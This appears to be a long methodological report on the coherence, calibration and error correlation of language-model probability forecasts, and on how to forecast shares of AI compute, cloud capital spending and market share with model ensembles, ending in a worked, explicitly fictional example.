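Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) between August and December 2025. They showed each model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or in some combination of them. They asked each of the 14 resulting questions in a separate session.

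The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. In a four-part split, those profits would correspond to excesses of about 0.8 and 80 points. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents, so it doesn't explain even the lowest profit. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

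The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this agreement follows from the repair theorem, which implies that a profit of 19.9 cents on 14 answers adds at least 0.003 to the Brier score. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.019. Daily stock returns are also very hard to predict, so differences in knowledge have little effect on the models' scores. The two rankings could agree less on questions where knowing the market matters.

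### How the question is asked

Andrews and Sarkar tested different prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked for all 14 probabilities in a single query, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the answers less coherent.

Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. Most of the incoherence therefore recurred in every pass, and averaging could not remove it.

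Irrelevant details made the forecasts more inconsistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The largest increases in inconsistency came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one reporting a gut feeling of 70%. A gut feeling might count as weak evidence, but it doesn't justify contradictory answers.

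Giving the model a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but giving it the company's name, a recent headline or a step-by-step forecasting procedure made them less coherent. One possible reason is that the model interprets a headline separately for each question. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised the profit.

The comparison between prompts suggests that asking for all the parts of a split in one query makes the answers more coherent, but it didn't measure accuracy. Parts that add up to the total can still be less accurate.

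### Newer models and hidden scenarios

More recent models give probabilities that add up to about 1 in simple tests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking separately for the probability of each possibility, such as each of three faults a pump might have. For every model, the median gap between the sum and 1 was 2 percentage points or less.

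Potash's harder test concerns scenarios. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives each source's record of past reports. The model must answer five questions in separate sessions: how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources is to be careful, how likely that source is to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each of those two cases. The correct answers fit together:

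$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their scenarios by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 points, respectively. Other models had larger gaps, and Potash reworded some of the questions to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce them, while Gemini's tended to persist. Models that wrote longer reasoning were not more consistent. Within every model, answers with large gaps were two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small gaps.

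The same identity applies to mean shares. A forecaster's expected share for company A must equal the average of the shares it expects in a boom and in a slump, weighted by the chance of each. An AI forecaster could break this rule even if its overall split and its split for each scenario all add up to 100, so checking the sums would not reveal the error.

### A second model that reads the reasoning

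Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with web search. They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, another model wrote related questions, such as the opposite question and, where possible, questions about the other outcomes in a complete set of exclusive possibilities. The forecaster answered the original and related questions separately.

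On the complete sets, the average squared excess was 0.224, which corresponds to a typical gap of 47 points between the sum and 100%. This is far worse than Potash's result, but the reason is uncertain. Potash supplied all the evidence in the prompt, whereas the GPT-5.1 forecaster searched the web for each question and could find different articles each time. The models also differ in age, and a few very large gaps affect an average of squares much more than a median.

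Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as a *reconciler*. It reads a group of related questions with the forecaster's first answers and written reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for errors on known outcomes, rule violations and large departures from the first answers. The table compares the reconciler with other methods. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared excess.

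| Method | Change in Brier score | Typical gap from 100% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | | 47 |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | 15 |
| Reconciler trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | 27 |
| Reconciler that reads ten runs of one question | −8.9% | 31 |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | 17 |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 reads the reasoning, no training | −5.8% | 43 |
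| Projection onto the nearest coherent answers | −2.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the rules, no reasoning | +4.0% | 0 |

The trained reconciler cut the squared excess by 90%, but the typical gap fell by only about two thirds, so its answers would still need an exact repair to add up. Projection made every set add up but improved accuracy much less. Repair helps little unless the excess is large. Only 369 of the questions belonged to a complete set of three or more outcomes.

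Most of the gain in accuracy had little to do with consistency. The reconciler was just as accurate without the consistency penalty, and almost as accurate when it read ten runs of a single question instead of a group of related questions. Without the written reasoning, its gain fell to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from projection, which also uses only the numbers. The benefit seems to come from a trained model weighing the evidence behind several answers, but it may not be much greater than the benefit of averaging ten runs, because the difference was not statistically significant.

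The last row shows a risk of asking for everything at once. GPT-5.1 received the related questions, its first answers and the rules, and returned numbers that added up perfectly but were less accurate than the originals. This can happen because a forecaster can satisfy a sum by changing the wrong number. The test differs somewhat from the single query that worked for Andrews and Sarkar, since the model was revising earlier answers and not starting afresh.

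### Training models to be coherent

Developers can calculate the arbitrage profit without knowing outcomes, so they can use it as a penalty in training. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this and cites a study in which training a model on forecasting outcomes made it more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models by deducting points whenever an opposing trader could profit from their answers. The profit available from the models' answers about an event and its opposite fell about a hundredfold. In the first experiment, however, half of the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved this without reducing accuracy on other tasks.

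The largest model, which had about 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost completely confident on most questions. Probabilities of 100% and 0% always add up, as do market shares that give one company the whole market. Tests of consistency should therefore also test calibration.

### Why ten runs are worth little more than one

Forecasters often average the forecasts from several runs or models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), for example, describes an ensemble that uses nine forecasts per question, from three models with three prompts each. Averaging helps less when the forecasts share more of the same errors.

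Suppose that $n$ forecasters are equally accurate, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average has $n$ variance terms and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}.$$

An average of $m$ independent forecasters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

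$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

The number $m$ is how many independent forecasters the ensemble is equivalent to. Ten runs with a correlation $r$ of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more runs barely helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 30 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
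| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula can also estimate the correlation between runs from the improvement that averaging produces. Averaging ten runs cut the GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score by 6.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.93, so the ten runs were equivalent to about 1.07 independent ones.

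### How strongly errors are correlated

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds. All three models are now old, and the figures may differ for current ones.

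On yes-or-no questions, a high correlation between models' errors doesn't prove that the models share a misconception. If an event has a 50% chance and two unrelated forecasters both say 50%, they will both be wrong by 50 points in the same direction, even though neither has made a mistake. Averaging can't remove that shared error, so the formula still gives the right answer.

Questions with a settled answer are better evidence of shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

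The closest study to forecasts of shares, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. It measured errors in powers of ten and split them into the model's average error on each question and the variation from run to run. The average error accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model. Thirty runs were therefore equivalent to only about 1.1 independent runs, and averaging them cut the typical error by only 1.7%.

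Single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from 30 such models would be worth about 1.65 independent answers. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. Correcting for this trend left most of the shared error in place.

### Making the errors less alike

Adding a forecast from a different model helps a pool more than adding another run of the same model, if the different model is nearly as accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team contained two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

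Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but excluding it lowered the best possible team score by 1.7 points, on a scale where forecasting 50% on every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two gave similar forecasts and could replace each other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions and report no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain.

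Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of one model, but none of their mixed teams was significantly better than the best model alone. A short calculation shows that when two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their equal average beats the better model only if the other's typical error is less than about 11% larger. With a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 23%.

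Runs from the same model should therefore be averaged first and counted as one forecast. Suppose an organiser has ten runs of one model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and one run of an equally accurate second model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of each of the ten. Averaging all 11 runs equally leaves 86% of a single run's squared error. Averaging the ten runs first, then averaging the result with the second model's forecast, leaves 78%.

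Debate between models is less promising. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of models exchange answers for three rounds, the spread of answers within each team fell by 93%, but the error its members shared stayed the same, so the teams looked much more certain than was justified.

Giving agents different evidence may help more than having them discuss. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses an idealised model to show that giving each agent some private evidence makes their errors less correlated. Agents that run on the same language model will tend to misread their private evidence in similar ways, which reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. When the forecasts are of related parts, however, separate searches are also a likely source of incoherence. An organiser could avoid this by giving each agent different evidence but asking each one for the complete split.

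### From events to shares

The evidence on incoherence applies only partly to shares. A model that forecasts each company's share in a separate session has no way to ensure that the numbers add up, just as with probabilities of exclusive outcomes, and the repair theorem covers both cases. But the size of the excess could be quite different, and none of these studies measured it for shares. Published market shares already add up to 100%, so a model that starts from last year's figures may have a small excess. If each search finds a different definition of the market, the excess could be larger than for events.

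The results on correlated errors are a better guide, because the formula works for any quantity with a squared error and researchers have already tested continuous ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models on factual questions, not forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) covers 28 models that teams submitted to a US Covid-19 forecasting hub. The ensemble could have improved by 97% if the models' errors had been unbiased and independent, but it improved by only 34%. These were epidemic models, not language models, but they show that forecasts of quantities can also have strongly correlated errors. Errors in market share forecasts are probably correlated too, since a surprise contract will throw off every forecast at once.

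High correlation between runs also makes an ensemble look more reliable than it is. Suppose five runs of an AI forecaster each have a typical error of 10 points on company A's share, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The runs' forecasts will have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, but their average will have a typical error of about 9.2 points. A linear pool of the five point forecasts would therefore be about half as wide as it should be. Widening it correctly requires using the model's past errors or having each run give a full distribution.

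## Forecasting splits of AI compute, funding and market share

No published study seems to have tested an ensemble of AI forecasters on continuous shares. An organiser who wants to forecast what percentage of the world's AI compute each company will own therefore has to combine methods tested on other problems. The organiser also has to decide what counts as the total, and for AI compute this choice greatly changes the shares.

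### China's four shares

China's share of the world's AI compute is anywhere from about 5% to about 18%, depending on what one measures.

| What the shares divide | China's share |
|---|---|
| Computing power owned by companies, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Computing power that has reached each country since 2022 | about 10% |
| Electrical power of the AI chips that companies own | about 11% |
| Number of AI chips | about 18% |

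All four figures come from data collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. The lowest is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which assigns chips to the companies that own them. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the share of compute that has ended up in China at 10%. Epoch AI notes that this includes chips that China makes itself.

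Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many counts as 2.3 H100s. According to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Chinese-language news report, China has a larger share of the chips than of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. Weaker chips also tend to need more electricity for the same work, which probably helps explain the 11% that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes from the ownership data.

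Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The 5% figure, which is about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, excludes these chips. Moving them from "other" owners to China would raise its share to between 6.5% and 13%.

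### Owning, using and paying

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so a split by owner gives them almost no share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That is about 9% of all the compute sold by then, but many of the chips sold weren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one and two quarters between sale and operation. OpenAI's share is 11% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use if the delay is one quarter, or 14.5% of roughly 12 million if it is two.

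The split also depends on whether it measures spending or computing power. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, or about 29% of their combined spending. But its computing power in December was 68% of OpenAI's, or 41% of their combined total. The bill covers the whole year, while computing power was measured at the end of it, so a company that is catching up has a larger share by the second measure. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives OpenAI's growth rate as threefold.

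Which supplier is largest can depend on whether share is measured in chips or computing power. Nvidia shipped 55% of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, Chinese makers shipped 41%, and other suppliers shipped the remaining 4%, according to the market data in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia over the past year as China's leading source of rated computing power.

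Shares of cloud revenue differ from shares of compute ownership, although the same companies lead both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, but they own about 55% of the world's AI compute. An AI company's share of a year's venture funding can depend on whether the organiser counts announcements or payments, for example if the company announces a $30 billion round in December and investors pay half of it the next year.

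Two versions of the same estimate can also disagree. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a newsletter about the same data, Epoch AI gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The gap between the two versions is about half as large as the change over the whole period. A usable question therefore has to be quite long:

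*What percentage of the computing power of all AI chips sold since 2022, in H100-equivalents, will each of these companies own at the end of 2027, according to the last version of Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners data published before July 1, 2028?*

### How Epoch AI makes the shares add up

Epoch AI's current figures correct earlier estimates that fell short of a disclosed total. Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but for most of 2025 it disclosed that large cloud companies made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Analysts had given Microsoft 21% and Amazon and Google 8% each, for a total of 37%, and Oracle was too small to account for the rest.

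Epoch AI adjusted the four shares using evidence about each company, rather than raising them all in proportion. It left Microsoft at 21%, because that fitted the company's capital spending, and raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each. It put Oracle at 7% to 8%, since Oracle spends about half as much as Meta and most of that goes on computing equipment. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported a lower combined share, and Epoch AI simply reduced all the companies' shares until they added up to 53%.

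"Other" is whatever share the named owners don't have, so any error in a named share produces an opposite error in "other". If the errors in the named shares are independent, the variance of "other" is the sum of their variances, which makes it the least certain number in the split. For Nvidia's chips, "other" is about a quarter of the total and covers dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it.

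Epoch AI also warns against comparing the intervals for two companies as if they were independent. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A is known to own 30% and company B 25%. A has between 2.4 and 3.6 million chips and B between 2 and 3 million. The intervals overlap, but A has more chips whatever the total is. Asking about shares avoids this problem because the uncertain total cancels out.

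### Spending plans for 2026

Company filings and earnings calls are a firmer source than estimates of chip ownership. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects statements that four large companies made during 2026 about their capital spending for the year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and shares use the midpoint of each range. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate.

| | January plan | July plan | October plan | Share in January (%) | Share in October (%) |
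|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 | 175 | 170 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 19.4 | 19.2 |

Taking the top of each October range gives a total of $740 billion and shares of 29.7%, 27.7%, 23.0% and 19.6%. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 30, 28, 23 and 20, which add up to 101. The middle of each range gives 30, 27, 23 and 19, which add up to 99. A total one point above or below 100 can therefore come from rounding alone, and keeping one decimal place brings the first list back to 100.

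The $740 billion is the sum of four companies' separate plans, not a budget they divide among themselves. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. That money didn't go to the other three, so the total fell and Amazon's share rose slightly although its plan stayed the same. Between January and July, Amazon raised its plan by 10%, but its share fell by a percentage point because the combined plans grew faster.

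The plans are also forecasts. The two columns of shares show that no company's share moved by more than 1.6 points between January and July, although the combined plan grew by about 13%. An organiser should therefore expect the last known split to be a strong baseline here, and should put most of the uncertainty about dollar amounts into the total. Errors in the dollar amounts tend to have the same sign, since all four companies raised their plans over that period.

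By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, or about 70% of the year's plan. Only the last quarter is still uncertain, so a 3-point error in a company's share of that quarter changes its share for the year by less than a point. Asking a model to forecast the whole year again would discard the spending figures already known.

These figures split total capital spending, which includes more than AI. Epoch AI points out that a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Amazon has 30% of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, but had about 19% of their combined AI computing power at the end of 2025.

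### Forecasts that people have published

Published forecasts of AI splits are mostly point forecasts for dates several years away, so nobody has scored them yet. Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%. That leaves 69% for the United States. Because the US share is the remainder, the shares add up, but any errors in the other three also affect the US figure. The US share is currently rising. 何 reports that the country received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, against 72% since 2022. The measures aren't identical, but a forecast of 69% needs an explanation of why the trend will reverse.

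Epoch AI gives a different kind of projection, which it calls a naive illustration. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% in five years. Compounding 20% at that rate gives 84% in the fifth year and 112% in the sixth.

The projection breaks the constraint because it treats the total as independent of its largest part. If the world's compute triples each year while the two leaders quadruple theirs, everyone else's growth has to slow, from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fifth. Epoch AI acknowledges that the leaders can't outgrow the industry forever, and expects either their growth to slow or the industry's to speed up.

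A forecaster can avoid the impossible result by applying growth rates to each part and then calculating the total. If the two leaders quadruple their compute every year and everyone else triples theirs, the ratio of the leaders' compute to everyone else's grows by a third each year, from 0.25 to about 1.05 after five years. The leaders' share is then 51%, and it keeps rising but never reaches 100%. The two answers differ by 33 points only because "triples" describes the world's compute in one and everyone else's in the other, and a prompt for an AI forecaster could easily leave unclear which is meant.

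### Prediction markets

Prediction markets can also produce splits, and the Dutch books described earlier give traders a reason to correct inconsistent prices. Suppose a market sells contracts on six companies, and only the contract on the company that owns the most AI compute at the end of next year pays $1. If the six prices add up to 95 cents, traders can buy the full set for a certain profit of 5 cents, and their buying pushes the prices up until the profit disappears.

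The pressure to correct prices is weaker when the answer is a year away. At 4% interest, the trader's 95 cents would have grown to 98.8 cents anyway, and a 1-cent fee would take most of the remaining 1.2 cents. Prices could keep adding up to 95 cents without anyone having a good reason to correct them.

Totals above $1 can last even longer. On an exchange where traders can't sell contracts they don't own, they can profit from such a total by buying the opposite contract on all six companies. Five of the six contracts will pay $1 each. If the original prices add up to $1.05, the opposite contracts cost $4.95 and pay $5, a return of only 1%. At 4% interest, the original prices would have to add up to more than about $1.19 for the trade to be worth making, even without fees.

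Exchanges can keep the contract prices adding up to about $1 by selling and buying back the full set for $1 at any time. When the prices add up to $1.05, a trader can buy a set from the exchange, sell the six contracts separately and take the profit immediately. Before using market prices in a pool, an organiser should check whether the exchange has such a rule, take the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, and correct any remaining excess.

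Prices like these give each company's probability of coming first. An organiser who wants expected shares needs contracts that pay in proportion to each company's share, like those in the earlier betting example. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa runs for research, have used this design for vote shares in US elections. A market on shares of AI compute could work the same way, although it would have to settle on an estimate instead of an official count.

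Contracts on thresholds are a weaker substitute. "Google will own more than 50%" and "Microsoft will own more than 50%" can't both pay out, so their prices shouldn't add up to more than $1. But if the threshold for each company is 20%, the contracts barely constrain one another's prices, and traders have no simple way to profit when the expected shares implied by the prices add up to 110%.

### A procedure for an AI ensemble

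Suppose an organiser asks two language models, X and Y, the long question above about compute ownership at the end of 2027. The organiser must first choose the parts, before either model answers. They might name every company that owned at least 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and group the rest together. Google then owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The last known split is therefore about 25% for Google, 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon, 11% for Meta, 6% for Oracle and 29% for everyone else.

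A rule written in advance stops the organiser from dropping an awkward company later. The prompt should also list who belongs to "everyone else", such as Chinese companies, CoreWeave (a cloud company that specialises in AI), xAI, smaller clouds and government projects, because a model given only the label may underestimate such a mixed group. It should include the last known split and its source so that every run uses the same definition of the market.

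Each model then answers a single query with several scenarios, each with a probability and a complete split. Asking for everything together makes a large excess less likely, as the last section explained, and the scenarios can show which shares move together. For example, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all rent compute to OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI could reduce purchases by all three. The numbers below are fictional.

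| Model X's scenarios | Probability | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Oracle | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 50% | 27 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 26 | 100 |
| AI labs and governments buy their own chips | 30% | 23 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 37 | 100 |
| Google sells many of its chips to AI labs | 20% | 34 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 31 | 110 |

In the third scenario, model X's shares add up to 110%. When the organiser shows X the sum, X finds that it counted the same chips twice, once for Google, which designed them, and once for the labs that bought them. This is a realistic mistake, since Epoch AI has so far assigned all of Google's chips to Google and plans to reconsider now that outside customers such as Anthropic are going to buy them. If the question counts chips by owner, the extra 10 points belong to "everyone else" and Google's share is 24%.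 Proportional repair would have left Google at 31%, but it is still the right fallback if the model can't find a mistake.

The organiser should also check that the scenarios are spread widely enough. The five named companies' combined share is 74%, 63% and 69% in model X's three scenarios. That share rose by 8 points in the seven quarters to the end of 2025, so an 11-point range is plausible for a forecast two years ahead. If all the scenarios had been between 70% and 72%, the organiser would have had to widen the spread, for instance by drawing simulated splits from a Dirichlet distribution around each one. A standard deviation of 6 points on the combined share would require a concentration parameter of about 56.

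After the correction, the probability-weighted average of Model X's scenarios is 25.2, 15.9, 12.2, 10.4, 6.0 and 30.3. The organiser averages each model's runs before pooling. The table shows the linear pool of the two models next to the last known split.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Oracle | Everyone else | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 25.2 | 15.9 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 30.3 | 10.5 |
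| Model Y | 21.0 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 33.1 | 48.4 |
| Linear pool | 23.1 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 31.7 | 21.7 |
| Last known split | 25 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 20.0 |
| Pool averaged with last known split | 24.1 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| Outcome | 27 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 30 | |

Comparing the pool with the last known split catches changes that nobody can explain. Model Y cuts Google from 25% to 21%, and the organiser should read its reasoning to see whether it has found evidence or used a different definition. If the outcome is the one in the last row, the pool's error is 21.7, which is smaller than the average of the two models' errors (29.5) but slightly larger than the error from repeating the old split. Averaging the pool with the old split gives a smaller error than either, because their errors partly cancel. A single invented outcome can't show that this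 works in general, but treating the last known split as one more member of the ensemble takes no extra forecasting and limits the damage from a bad model.

The organiser should score the simulated splits with the energy score, and should fix the score, the list of parts and the version of the data in advance.

Scores on this question will still be rough, because the outcome is an estimate. Epoch AI puts the computing power of Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. If everything else is held at its central estimate, Google's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 could have been from about 22% to 27%. Differences of a point or two between forecasters are smaller than that range, so the organiser would learn more by first testing the ensemble on splits with an exact outcome. One example is the four companies' capital spending,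 which they will report in their accounts within weeks of the end of the year.
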